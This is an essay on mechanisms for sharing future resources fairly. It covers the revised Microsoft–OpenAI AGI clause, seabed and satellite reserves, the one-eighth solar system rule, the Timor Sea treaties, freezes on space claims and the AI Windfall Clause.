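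As far as the public record shows, the panel never had to decide. In February 2026, the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, they replaced the arrangement with fixed terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that other companies can now get one too. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The cap is reportedly $38 billion, though Reuters could not verify the report (Mint, *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*).

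The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft no longer had to fear losing its access, and OpenAI could now sell its products through other cloud companies. The April changes were at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies could renegotiate often and quickly without a scheduled date because each still had something the other wanted.

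Their success shows that a clause that leaves a major question open can burden a company that needs to plan, and that the parties may make concessions to remove it before the question arises. It does not show that a panel of experts would have failed. In quasi-option terms, OpenAI's freedom to end the licence was a risk for Microsoft, and OpenAI gave up that freedom in exchange for other benefits.

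People outside the two companies had no part in this exchange. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the original clause would have kept its most powerful systems out of Microsoft's commercial licence. But the parties to a contract can normally change it by agreement, and O'Keefe notes that they usually cannot give up this right. If drafters want an AGI clause to protect the public, they have to give someone who is not a party to the contract the power to block changes.

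## Reserved and escrowed shares of future resources

Drafters can also protect outsiders with a reserved share, a portion of a resource set aside for claimants or uses to be decided later. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project, for instance, keeps 10% of the shares for countries that follow its rules. Future generations and digital people cannot bargain over space resources today, so they depend entirely on what others leave for them.

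Whoever sets up a reserve has to decide how to measure the share, who holds it, what releases it, and what stops the holder from spending it. The answers depend on the resource. Suppose the thirty states in the asteroid example want to reserve a tenth for countries that join later.

| | Part of the asteroid | Part of the income | An asset in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hold back | A tenth of the metal, still in the rock | A tenth of each year's revenue | Money or shares that already exist |
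| How they measure it | Geological surveys | Audited accounts | A count or valuation of the deposit |
| Who holds it | The states' common agency | A public fund | An independent third party |
| What releases it | An application from a new member | The fund's payment rules | An event named in the contract |
| How latecomers lose it | The reserved part turns out to be poor, or someone mines it | The company hides revenue, or the states raid the fund | The asset loses its value, or the third party fails |

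A reserved share of unmined metal is hard to spend quickly, but it is useless to a country that cannot mine. Holding the share as money in a fund would make it useful to any country, but also easier for the states that hold it to spend. If those states control the fund and also vote on their own budgets, a single bad year might tempt them to empty it. They could guard against this by normally limiting withdrawals to the fund's investment returns and letting an independent trustee veto any withdrawal of principal.

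### Why escrow cannot hold future wealth

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. This works for a house sale because the buyer's money exists and the escrow agent can refuse to give it to either side. But as Forethought's paper on early deals points out, people cannot deposit wealth they do not have yet. For future wealth, the agent would hold only a promise and would need a court to enforce it.

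A deposit of today's money may also be far too small. Suppose two people each deposit $100,000 and agree that the winner of a bet about the future takes both sums. If the government then gives every citizen a claim on the stars worth $10 million, the winner's $100,000 gain is only 1% of the value of the loser's claim.

However, an escrow agent can hold something that exists today and will gain value if the future wealth arrives, such as shares in a company. Suppose a company has 100 shares and deposits 10 of them for the public. The founders could later issue another 100 shares to themselves, cutting the public's stake from 10% to 5%, or sell the company's best assets cheaply to another firm they own. The contract would have to forbid both, and somebody would need the right to sue on the public's behalf. For distant stars, there is no company whose shares could go into escrow.

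### Two equal sites on the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction for countries that were too poor to mine them. Lumps of rock there, called nodules, contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Article 137, reprinted in the United Nations' *Law of the Sea* (2022), gives all rights in these resources to "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf, and nobody can own the minerals until they have been recovered under its rules.

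An applicant for a new site has to propose an area large and valuable enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its data on both. Under the treaty, the Authority normally has 45 days to choose which part to reserve. The applicant gets the other part once its contract is signed. Only developing countries and the Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the Authority, may apply to use the reserved part, though the Enterprise can bring in other partners.

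This is like letting one child cut a cake and another choose a slice, except that the child who cuts knows much more about the cake. Suppose an applicant knows that one half is worth 140 and the other 60. If its data make the halves look equal and the Authority picks at random, the applicant gets 100 on average, no more than it would get from an equal split. But if its data make the poor half look slightly better, the Authority will choose that half and leave the applicant with 140.

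The Authority's experts check the data, but the data can be sparse. Contractors took samples 10–15 km apart in some reserved areas and up to 100 km apart in others (International Seabed Authority, 2024), so the Authority knows the area of the seabed it holds much more accurately than the seabed's value.

### What the 1994 agreement changed

The original convention gave the Enterprise help to start mining. Contractors had to offer it their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equally good technology elsewhere, and member states had to fund one mine site. But the seabed provisions kept some states from joining, and by 1990 commercial mining looked unlikely before the next century. To attract the major industrial countries, negotiators agreed in 1994 to keep the reserved areas but remove much of the support:

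- Member states no longer have to pay for the Enterprise's mine, and it must begin through joint ventures.
- The Enterprise and developing countries have to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority may ask contractors to help.
- A contractor that gave up an area has the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the area within 15 years, the contractor can apply for it, but must offer the Enterprise a partnership in good faith.
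- A review of the whole system at any time, on the Council's recommendation, replaces the review conference that the convention had required.

The 15 years start when the Authority reserves the area or when the Enterprise begins to operate independently of the Authority's staff, whichever is later. On a natural reading, contractors cannot reclaim an area while the staff still run the Enterprise. The intended users therefore kept their reserve but lost much of their ability to use it. But without these concessions, the countries best able to mine the seabed might have stayed outside the system.

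By 2024, applicants had contributed 1,390,549 square kilometres of nodule areas to the reserve. Seven contractors, sponsored by Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica, had received 502,411 of these, or about 36%. The Authority's brief lists no areas allocated to the Enterprise. It gives two figures for the remaining area, 839,218 and 963,119 square kilometres, but subtracting the allocated areas from the total leaves 888,138.

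The seven contractors hold more than a third of the 19 nodule contracts counted in the International Seabed Authority's *Status of Exploration Activities in the Area* (2024). Developing countries have therefore used the reserve to start exploring, but these contracts do not permit commercial mining. About a quarter of the allocated area went to contractors sponsored by China and Singapore, which were not among the countries most likely to be left behind.

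For polymetallic sulphides, another kind of deposit, the Authority lets applicants either contribute a reserved area or offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture. Every applicant has chosen the stake. This postpones the contribution until there is a business to share, but it leaves no reserved sites for developing countries to explore in the meantime.

The reserve also depends on states accepting the Authority's control. *Outside the Rules*, a briefing by the campaign groups Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace, describes a US licensing process that bypasses the Authority. The convention's members must not recognize rights to minerals taken outside its rules, but refusing recognition would not restore nodules that had already been mined.

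### A satellite position for every country

Geostationary satellites need enough distance between them to avoid interfering with one another's signals. In most frequency bands, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives priority to countries that file for a position first, as long as they start using it within a set period. Poorer countries feared that the best positions would be taken before they could afford satellites. In 1988, the ITU therefore adopted a plan that allots every member country a position and frequencies in certain bands, for a satellite serving its own territory.

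A country keeps its allotment even if it does not use it. Most countries have never put their own satellite into their reserved position. Satellites are expensive, and few small countries have enough domestic customers to pay for one. Countries can cooperate on a regional system, and other operators may use the same bands if they protect the national allotments from interference.

The plan gives each country its own allotment, while the seabed reserve is a common pool from which the first eligible applicant can take a site. A pool leaves less of the resource idle because countries that are ready can start using it, but the fastest of the poorer countries may take the best parts. Separate allotments protect the slowest countries but leave more idle. Idleness is less of a problem in orbit than on the seabed, because somebody else can use an orbital position for thirty years without wearing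 it out, as long as the owner makes sure that the tenant then leaves.

New technology can make a reserve outdated, however. The ITU based the original plan on the satellites and antennas of the 1980s and had to revise its technical standards in 2007. A reserve of star systems might similarly be measured in the wrong terms if, for example, future industries valued energy much more than metal.

### The one-eighth rule

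A reserve can also protect everyone against running out of resources. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. All generations would share this eighth. The exploitable materials exclude the Sun's, and might exclude Jupiter's if its gravity made extraction impractical.

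Elvis and Milligan would leave the other seven eighths as wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes stricter proposals that would keep planets and moons as untouched as possible because people have ethical obligations towards them. Elvis and Milligan are mainly worried about depletion, so they would consider lifting the limit if the economy stopped growing exponentially, or if people could reliably stop its growth whenever they chose.

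Elvis and Milligan measure the share flexibly. They would generally count surface area on planets and large moons, and mass in the asteroid belt. People could use more than an eighth of one region if they used less of a comparable one, and metal from the dwarf planet Ceres might count double to encourage companies to mine elsewhere. Elvis and Milligan admit that companies would push for whichever measure let them mine more. They also doubt that one authority could govern the whole solar system, and prefer continuing negotiation between the people with a stake in it. The reserve would therefore have no single holder who could stop others from using it up.

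They chose one eighth because an economy that has used this much needs only three more doublings to use everything: from an eighth to a quarter, then a half, then the whole. The same reasoning gives a general formula. If total use doubles at a steady rate and people have already used a fraction *f* of the resource, then:

Time left = doubling time × log₂(1/*f*)

The logarithm counts the doublings between *f* and the whole. With *f* = 1/8 it equals 3, so a doubling time of 20 years, which corresponds to growth of about 3.5% a year, leaves 60 years to stop growing. Elvis and Milligan estimate that reaching the limit at this rate would take about 400 years. An eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known iron reserves, so the limit would barely restrict anyone today. Elvis and Milligan want to adopt it early because companies that depend on further growth will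 resist it later.

### Reserves under very fast growth

The one-eighth rule always gives three doublings of warning, but doublings take much less time if growth accelerates. With a doubling time of one year, the warning lasts three years. In the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers an economy that doubles every six months and thinks even political leaders would find it highly destabilizing. At that rate, the warning would last only 18 months.

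| Doubling time | Time left after using one eighth | Limit that leaves 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | One half |
| 5 years | 15 years | One sixteenth |
| 1 year | 3 years | About one millionth |
| 6 months | 18 months | About one trillionth |

Elvis and Milligan reject limits as low as a sixteenth because a small error in the growth rate could then cause a large error in predicting when resources will run out. This objection is reasonable if growth stays near 3.5%, but it assumes that the three doublings from an eighth to full use provide enough time. Under faster growth, a much lower limit might still leave plenty to use at first. By their estimates, a millionth of the asteroid belt's iron would be about twelve times the Earth's known reserves. If use doubled every year, people would reach that limit about 17 years before they reached an eighth.

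The drafters could instead choose how much warning they need and adjust the limit as growth changes. But suppose they want 20 years of warning and have used a quarter of a resource when the doubling time of use falls from 20 years to five. Their limit drops from a half to a sixteenth, and they have already used four times that much. To avoid this, they would have to set the limit in advance for the fastest growth they consider plausible. Growth could also keep accelerating after they reached the limit. With three doublings left, if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would have 21 months instead of three years.

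Finding more resources would not delay exhaustion for long. Elvis and Milligan suggest that the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may contain ten times as much material as the main asteroid belt. That would allow use to double a little over three more times, which would take about three and a half years if use doubled every year. Long journeys would probably prevent use from growing that fast in the Kuiper Belt, although companies might exhaust closer resources first.

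Measurement could also take too long. At the 2017 rate of 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once would take about 130 years. Faster industry could launch more probes, but drafters may still have to reserve regions before they know what is in them. They could first reserve a varied sample of regions and allow exchanges later, so that one poor survey could not ruin the whole reserve.

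### When people can sell their claims

A reserve may survive until its release date and still fail its intended owners if they sold their claims too early. In Moorhouse's example, most Russians did this with the privatization vouchers that the government began issuing in 1992. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and people could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it for cash. The vouchers expired in 1994, so people could not keep them until they knew more.

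The vouchers were only one reason wealth became so concentrated. Managers and workers could also buy large stakes in their own companies on favourable terms. In 1995, the government borrowed from banks against its shares in some of the largest oil and metals companies, and when it did not repay the loans, well-connected bankers gained control of those companies cheaply. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented either of these transfers.

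A government could ban sales of claims on future resources or adopt something like Moorhouse's 10% cap. Suppose every citizen has an equal claim and the richest 1% buy everything the others are allowed to sell. The buyers end up with all the claims if sales are unrestricted, 10.9% under a 10% cap, and their original 1% under a ban.

A cap on how much of their claims people can sell would let them raise some money in an emergency or insure themselves against an uncertain future, which a ban on sales would prevent. But a cap requires a central register, because otherwise one person could sell a tenth of a claim to each of ten buyers. A ban would need to cover loans secured on the claims, or lenders could take the claims when borrowers defaulted. Forethought points out that even if nobody could own future resources privately, people might still try to trade votes or political support to affect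 how those resources are used.

A government unsure which rule is better should start by banning sales, because it can allow them later but would struggle to take claims back from buyers. It could permit sales up to a cap after the claims had produced an income for several years. Sellers would then have some evidence of what they were giving up, which most Russians did not have in 1992.

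## Claims frozen pending agreement

A reserved share needs an owner who can set it aside, just as the seabed reserve needs an authority that states accept. If two parties claim the same resource, neither can set a share aside alone. They may still want to use the resource before they settle who owns it. A without-prejudice clause lets them do so by providing that nothing they do in the meantime strengthens or weakens anyone's claim.

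Without such a clause, cooperating is risky. If a state lets its neighbour drill in disputed waters, the neighbour may later argue in court that the state accepted the neighbour's rights there. If the two share the revenue equally, each may fear that the other will cite the split as proof that half is a fair share.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea nevertheless requires neighbours that have not yet agreed on a sea boundary to "make every effort to enter into provisional arrangements of a practical nature". Articles 74(3) and 83(3), reproduced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission* (2018), set out this duty and also require states not to jeopardize the final agreement in the meantime. A state that negotiates sincerely but reaches no provisional arrangement has not broken the duty to make every effort.

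The *2006 Treaty between Australia and the Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste*, as published by the Centre for International Law, contains a detailed without-prejudice clause. By signing, neither state changes its legal position, gives up a claim or recognizes the other's. Neither may use anything that happens as a result of the treaty to support its claim. An earlier treaty between the two, published by the Timorese research group La'o Hamutuk, was broader, covering all acts "while this Treaty is in force". Under the 2006 wording, a state that licensed drilling just outside a shared area might argue that the drilling was not a result of the treaty and could therefore support its claim.

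### Three treaties for the Timor Sea

Australia and Indonesia agreed on a seabed boundary in 1972 but left a gap opposite what was then Portuguese Timor. Indonesia occupied the territory in 1975, and in 1989 it agreed with Australia to split the petroleum revenue from part of the gap equally. Timor-Leste became independent on 20 May 2002 and signed the Timor Sea Treaty with Australia the same day. Timor-Leste wanted a boundary halfway between the two coasts, while Australia argued that a deep trough near Timor separated two continental shelves. The treaty left this dispute open and gave Timor-Leste 90% of the petroleum revenue from a joint area.

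However, most of the Greater Sunrise gas fields, the largest known resource, lay outside the joint area. The two governments attributed 20.1% of the gas to the joint area and the rest to Australia, so Timor-Leste would have received 90% of that 20.1%, or about 18% of the revenue.

The 2006 treaty raised this to half, but it also froze the boundary dispute for fifty years from 2007. During that time, neither state could press its claim against the other, take it to court or raise it in an international organization, and neither had to negotiate a boundary.

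| Agreements | Boundary claims | Timor-Leste's share of government revenue from extracting Greater Sunrise gas |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 and 2003 | Open | About 18% |
| 2006 | Frozen for fifty years | 50% |
| 2018 | Settled, though parts of the line may move later | 70% if the gas goes to Timor-Leste, 80% if it goes to Australia |

Under an exception to the freeze, a state could continue its activities, and even authorize new ones, wherever its laws had allowed them on 19 May 2002, the day before Timor-Leste became independent. In letters attached to the treaty, Australia stated that it would continue its activities outside the joint area, and Timor-Leste confirmed that it had no laws of its own there on that date. The exception was written to apply equally to both states, but only Australia could use it. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's report, Australia authorized the development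 of three oil fields, Corallina, Laminaria and Buffalo, just west of the joint area.

### How Timor-Leste ended the freeze

Either government could end the 2006 treaty on three months' notice if Greater Sunrise had no approved development plan within six years, or was not producing within ten. The companies with rights to the gas wanted to send it to an existing plant in Darwin, Australia, while Timor-Leste wanted a pipeline to its own coast. They did not agree on a plan, so Timor-Leste could have ended the treaty from February 2013.

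Timor-Leste had good reasons to hesitate before ending the 2006 treaty. If anyone later produced gas from Greater Sunrise, the whole treaty would come back into force, including the freeze on claims. The 2006 treaty had also given the 2002 treaty the same duration as its own, so ending one might have ended both. Timor-Leste could hardly risk losing its 90% share of the joint area under the 2002 treaty, because its petroleum fund paid for 82% of the government's budget in 2016.

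Timor-Leste therefore first put pressure on Australia in other ways. In April 2013, it started an arbitration that challenged the validity of the 2006 treaty. Macao News' *Australia and Timor-Leste announce progress on gas fields* recounts how Australian spies had planted listening devices near the Timorese prime minister's office during negotiations over oil and gas. Earlier that year, Timor-Leste had joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Australia had opted out of binding rulings on its sea boundaries, but the law firm Fietta explains that another state can then start compulsory conciliation. Both states must take part, but neither has to accept the result.

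In April 2016, Timor-Leste became the first state to use this procedure. Australia objected that the freeze prohibited the proceedings. According to The Diplomat's *The Precedent Setting Timor-Leste and Australia UNCLOS Case* (2016), Australia also argued that the dispute dated from 2002, before the Convention applied between the two countries. The five conciliators, two of whom Australia had appointed, unanimously decided that they could proceed.

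They then proposed a package of concessions. Timor-Leste gave notice to end the 2006 treaty and dropped two arbitrations. Australia agreed that the 2002 treaty would continue in its original form and that the freeze would not return if gas production began. It also took an area that Timor-Leste claimed out of a planned offer to oil companies. The 2006 treaty ended on 10 April 2017, about forty years early.

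The talks had their own without-prejudice rules, so neither government could use what the other said there in later litigation. But the conciliators concluded that it had also been essential for both sides to give up some of the leverage they were keeping in case the talks failed.

The two governments signed a new *Treaty between the Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018), which set a boundary partly along the halfway line. Timor-Leste received all future revenue from the other fields in the old joint area. It also gained the Buffalo field, but the treaty ruled out compensation for oil that companies had already extracted there under Australian licences. The Laminaria and Corallina fields stayed with Australia for the rest of their productive lives.

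Parts of the boundary can still move automatically, without being renegotiated, once Timor-Leste and Indonesia agree on their own boundary. But the western part will not move until the Laminaria and Corallina petroleum fields are exhausted, and the eastern part will not move until the Greater Sunrise field is.

Timor-Leste succeeded because the pipeline dispute had given it a right to leave the treaty, Australia could not refuse to attend the conciliation, and the arbitrations gave Timor-Leste something to trade. Australia also wanted to repair the relationship, which the dispute had damaged. If Greater Sunrise had started producing on schedule, Timor-Leste would have had no right to leave, and the conciliators could not have forced Australia to give up the freeze before 2057.

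### A joint area that has lasted

Malaysia and Thailand have kept a similar arrangement for much longer. In 1979, they agreed to jointly develop an area of the Gulf of Thailand that both claimed, and to share the costs and revenue equally for fifty years. If they have not settled the boundary by 2029, the arrangement continues. Neither country has an obvious reason to feel cheated by an equal split, and pipelines carry gas from the area to both. They are also closer in power than Australia and Timor-Leste.

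The arrangement has provided gas but no boundary. If the gas runs out first, the two countries will have split the most valuable thing in the area equally, wherever they eventually draw the line. Whenever parties jointly develop a resource that can run out, they can reserve their rights to the area indefinitely, but they cannot divide the resource again once it is used up.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 preserves each state's position on existing territorial claims and bans new claims while the treaty is in force. Nothing anyone does in Antarctica during that time can support a claim or count against one. Some countries have built far more research stations than others, so they would not start from equal positions if the freeze ended.

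### What changes while claims stay the same

Negotiators deciding what to do with the gas have to take existing pipelines into account, even though a court deciding who owns it can ignore them. Under the interim treaties, companies built a 500-kilometre pipeline from Bayu-Undan, another field in the joint area, to the plant in Darwin. By early 2017, Timor-Leste had received about $23.5 billion in revenue from extraction at Bayu-Undan and Australia about $2.4 billion. Timor-Leste argued that Australia had received 55% of the benefits once taxes on processing and wider economic effects were included. Australia disputed this, and the conciliators did not find either side's analysis fully convincing.

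The pipeline's effect on the later talks is clearer. The companies could reuse it for Greater Sunrise, but only if the governments decided before the owners of the Darwin plant promised its capacity to another field. A choice made under the interim arrangement had created both the companies' preferred option and a deadline for the governments. The 2018 treaty partly corrected for this by giving Timor-Leste an extra 10% of the revenue if the gas goes to Darwin.

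Investment can shift bargaining power even if a freeze protects both claims perfectly. Suppose two states have equally strong claims to a gas field worth 100 units, and a plant to process the gas costs 40. If they cannot agree, a court will award the whole field to one of them at even odds. Each can expect 30 units from going to court, so they might agree to build one plant and take 30 units each.

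Now suppose one state has already built a suitable plant for a neighbouring field. It can expect 50 units from going to court, while the other can still expect 30. If they agree to use the existing plant, they have 100 units to share. Splitting the gain from agreement equally gives the first state 60 units and the second 40. The second state benefits from the plant too, but its share has fallen from half to two fifths.

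Extraction, settlement, better technology and private survey data can all have similar effects. The conciliators seem to have recognized the problem, because they asked both governments not to alter the status quo during the talks. Australia put this into practice by withdrawing the area it had planned to offer to oil companies.

Timor-Leste was also fortunate that the most valuable field in dispute, Greater Sunrise, had not been developed. It is still undeveloped, so the 2018 shares apply to all of its gas. Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Agrees to Sell Greater Sunrise Stake to TIMOR GAP* (2026) reports that the Australian company Woodside has agreed to sell its third of the project to Timor-Leste's state oil company, which plans to bring the gas ashore in Timor-Leste. The country's petroleum minister does not expect production before 2034, according to Clark in *Le Timor oriental prend le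 contrôle du projet gazier Greater Sunrise*.

### Freezing claims beyond the solar system

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies through claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. It covers what companies may do in much less detail. MacAskill notes in an essay published by Forethought that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. For example, lawyers disagree about whether a company that cannot own an asteroid may own the metal it extracts. The treaty also provides no institution to divide the resources or settle disputes over them.

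MacAskill suggests that new space laws or treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of resources there, conditional on international agreement. Alternatively, the clause could allow such travel only if inspectors verified that its purpose was scientific. He thinks an advocate might get a clause like this adopted without much resistance. Negotiators presumably consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, so they would seem to give up little today by agreeing. For the same reason, they may give little thought to enforcing it.

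A useful freeze on claims to other stars has to cover launches as well as ownership. If it covered only ownership, a state could send probes to build industry around other stars while insisting that ownership of those stars was still undecided, and nobody could call the probes back.

Within the solar system, the main problem is growth. Suppose two states have equal claims to the asteroid belt, but one starts building industry there five years before the other. If each state's industry doubles every year, the first will stay 32 times larger for as long as both grow at that rate, and it could gain this lead without claiming any asteroids.

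To remain neutral, a freeze would have to restrict at least the following:

- Launches: nobody sends probes that can reproduce or build industry beyond the solar system, and inspectors check scientific probes before they leave.
- Extraction: each party stays within an agreed limit, or pays the proceeds into a joint account.
- Construction: nobody builds bases, power stations or defences that would let them control the best sites.
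- Information: parties share their survey data, so that one side does not negotiate knowing far more than the others.
- Preparation: nobody stockpiles probes to launch on the day the freeze ends.
- Exceptions: any allowance for existing activities has to be one that latecomers can use too, unlike Australia's in the Timor Sea.
- Indirect action: the same limits apply to companies, AI systems and allied states that act on a party's behalf.

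These restrictions would rule out many profitable uses of space and still would not be perfectly neutral. A state with better AI and rockets could keep improving them on Earth and be further ahead when the freeze ended. If the drafters restricted that research too, the leading state would lose an advantage it already had, so it would probably demand something in return. The drafters could offer it a larger share of the joint account, much as Australia offered Timor-Leste more gas revenue in 2006. But no government should come to depend on the payment so much that it cannot afford to end the arrangement.

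Weaker states would also need a procedure that the leading state could not refuse to join, like the conciliation Timor-Leste used, but it would have to work much faster. Timor-Leste signed a boundary treaty two years after starting conciliation, and the gas stayed in place during that time. In two years, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would get almost two light-years away.

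## Pledges to share windfall profits

Freezing claims requires states to agree with one another, but a single company can promise on its own to share wealth it may never have. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract in which an AI developer commits, while enormous profits are still unlikely, to give away a rising share of them if they ever come. They generally define a windfall as profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the world economy's yearly output, and found no company in history that had earned that much.

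### What a company would owe

Their illustrative formula works like income tax. Each year, the company would give away:

- nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product;
- 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product;
- 20% of any profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of any profits above 10%.

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe 0% of the first 0.1, 1% of the next 0.9 and 20% of the last 1:

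(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product

This is a little over a tenth of its profits. The table gives the amounts in dollars for a world economy of $120 trillion.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Profits | Amount owed | Share of profits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
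| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

The small payments below 1% are about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. They would test the system while little money was at stake, and would make it harder for the company to claim later that the promise was never serious.

The formula works best if one company earns nearly all the profits. Nine companies that each earned 1% of gross world product would together owe about a twentieth of what one company earning 9% would owe, even though workers who lost their jobs to AI might need just as much help.

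### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. They estimate that the pledge's expected cost at signing is only $649 million, because the payments are unlikely and far away. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their calculation reduces the value of a payment by 10% for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.

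If the company instead had a 50% chance of earning those profits starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $1.7 trillion. Like the early deals that Moorhouse recommends, the pledge depends on companies not knowing whether they will earn a windfall, because a company that expects one has a strong reason not to sign.

The legal argument for a pledge also depends on a windfall being unlikely. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if they believe this helps the company, but the gift has to be reasonable. Courts have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company could owe more than that in a windfall year, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should consider the pledge's expected cost at signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg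 in 2005, when the company was worth far less than it was later. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the original decision unreasonable. On this reasoning, directors who wait until a windfall is likely may find the pledge harder to justify legally.

### Would a court make the company pay?

The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and passes it on. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up aid programmes, this is an ordinary contract. American courts have also traditionally favoured promises to charities, even if the charity gives nothing back.

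English law may offer less protection. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, explains that courts base damages on their estimate of the chance that a claimant has lost something, but award nothing for a chance they regard as "remote speculation". If a developer broke its contract when its own engineers saw a 50% chance of a windfall, but the judge accepted only 1%, the distributor would receive a fiftieth of what it had lost. The low odds that make the promise inexpensive to sign can therefore also reduce the damages for breaking it.

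A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise instead of paying damages, but English courts will not do this if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with someone else who acted in good faith. The essay recommends that the distributor give something in return and that the company promise a special class of shares, because judges are more likely to order the delivery of something unique. It also suggests letting experts assess the damages, though the company would want to appoint experts sceptical about AI.

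These improvements help only while companies obey courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be one of the world's most powerful organizations and might bribe or threaten officials. They suggest that the company should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI system that would help in court. But the distributor would have to rely on the same company to keep those promises.

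### How the money could disappear

A company could avoid its pledge by booking profits in another firm that has not signed. The contract can prevent the simplest version of this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. Selling the technology to an outsider is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would gain the company nothing, because the pledge would cover the sale price as profit.

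If the pledged rates rise with profits, however, a developer can reduce what it owes by selling a technology early. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of earning 9% of gross world product in a single year, and otherwise earns nothing. If the developer keeps it, the distributor can expect about 0.16% of gross world product. If the developer first sells it for its expected earnings, 0.9% of gross world product, the distributor gets only 0.008%. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid the sale of key technology unless the buyer took on the pledge.

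A company can also avoid paying by reinvesting. If it spends most of its income on research and data centres, it may report little profit for years while it becomes extremely powerful. Drafters could instead base the payments on the company's market value, which managers cannot easily hold down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but paying in shares would avoid this problem.

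Investors may also prefer rivals that have made no such pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company sell new shares whose owners would be paid from any windfall profits before the distributor. But the more of these shares the company sells, the less may be left for the distributor.

The parties could also agree to weaken the pledge, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they replaced the AGI clause. If the company's managers choose the distributor's board, they effectively control both sides of the negotiation.

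A government may tax or seize windfall profits before a company can share them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot stop this, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the pledge. A national tax would mostly benefit that country's citizens, so they suggest that an independent body decide which taxes should count.

Taxes and the pledge could also add up to more than a company's additional profit, because the formula uses profits before tax. If a government took 60% of each additional dollar and the pledge took 50%, the company would lose ten cents on each additional dollar it earned. Using profits after tax would solve this, but a country could then reduce what the rest of the world receives by raising its own taxes.

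Finally, there may be nobody ready to take the money. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

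O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should benefit from a windfall, including whether to divide the money equally between countries or between people, and whether poorer countries should get more. A universal basic income would be simple and, in an obvious sense, fair, but they note that some health programmes do more good per dollar than cash. If the company and the distributor put off these questions until the money arrives, every group with a claim will have far more reason to fight over the answer.

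### Could a pledge make a race worse?

Some of the money might also end up under the control of the person who made the pledge. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay from about 2023, argues that this would make winning the AI race more attractive. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and so receives 10% of its profits. If the company pledges half of its profits to causes the chief executive chooses, he or she keeps only 5% for private spending but controls another 50%. Someone with strong political views might prefer that. Rival executives would have more to fear from losing to a person whose politics they dislike, and any shares they owned in the winning company would earn them less.

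The illustrative brackets make this less of a problem than the example implies, since a company would owe only about a tenth of its profits if they equaled 2% of gross world product, and a third if they equaled 20%. One reader also replied that the original proposal sends the money to trusts that the developer does not control. The essay's author answered that managers would in practice greatly influence how such a trust was set up, and said they knew of no company that had created a binding one.

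The essay's own remedy is more convincing. If all developers named the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by pledging equal cash payments to every person on Earth, each would care less about who won. Supervision by a company's board would help less, because a board might stop a chief executive from buying yachts but would probably not overrule his or her choice of charities.

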